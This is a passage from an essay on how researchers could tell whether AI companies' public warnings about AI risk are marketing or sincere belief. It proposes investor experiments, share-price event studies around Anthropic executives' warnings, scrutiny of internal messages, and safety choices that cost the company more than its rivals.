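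#### What would separate the explanations

Calling an AI company's warnings marketing confuses whether they benefit the company with whether it issues them for that reason. The benefits are easier to test. Researchers could show business customers and investors the same description of a model, with or without a warning from its developer, and ask what they would pay for the model or for shares in the company. If the warning made no difference or lowered the amount they would pay, the marketing theory would be much weaker.

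Researchers could now run a second test by comparing Anthropic's share price before and after its executives give a warning, allowing for movements in the wider market and in other AI stocks. They would need many warnings, because swings in the share price could easily hide the effect of one speech. The shares moved from below the offer price to 45% above it in about two weeks. Researchers would also have to exclude warnings that accompanied a new model, since investors might be reacting to the model.

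Motives are harder to establish. Internal messages would help most, and a court case might make some of them public. If executives gave colleagues much lower estimates of the danger than they gave reporters, or if marketing staff planned the warnings, the critics would have strong evidence. If the private estimates matched the public ones, that would support the companies, but it wouldn't answer Ball, who already accepts that the companies seem to believe what they say.

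A company's choices can also reveal its motives when safety and profit conflict. According to thezvi, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it will take the other steps in a plan called "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry does. A company using safety to restrain its rivals would do this, but so might a sincere company that believed slowing down alone would hand the lead to someone less careful. Support for a rule that hurt Anthropic more than its competitors would be much better evidence of sincerity, and business reporters are well placed to identify such rules.
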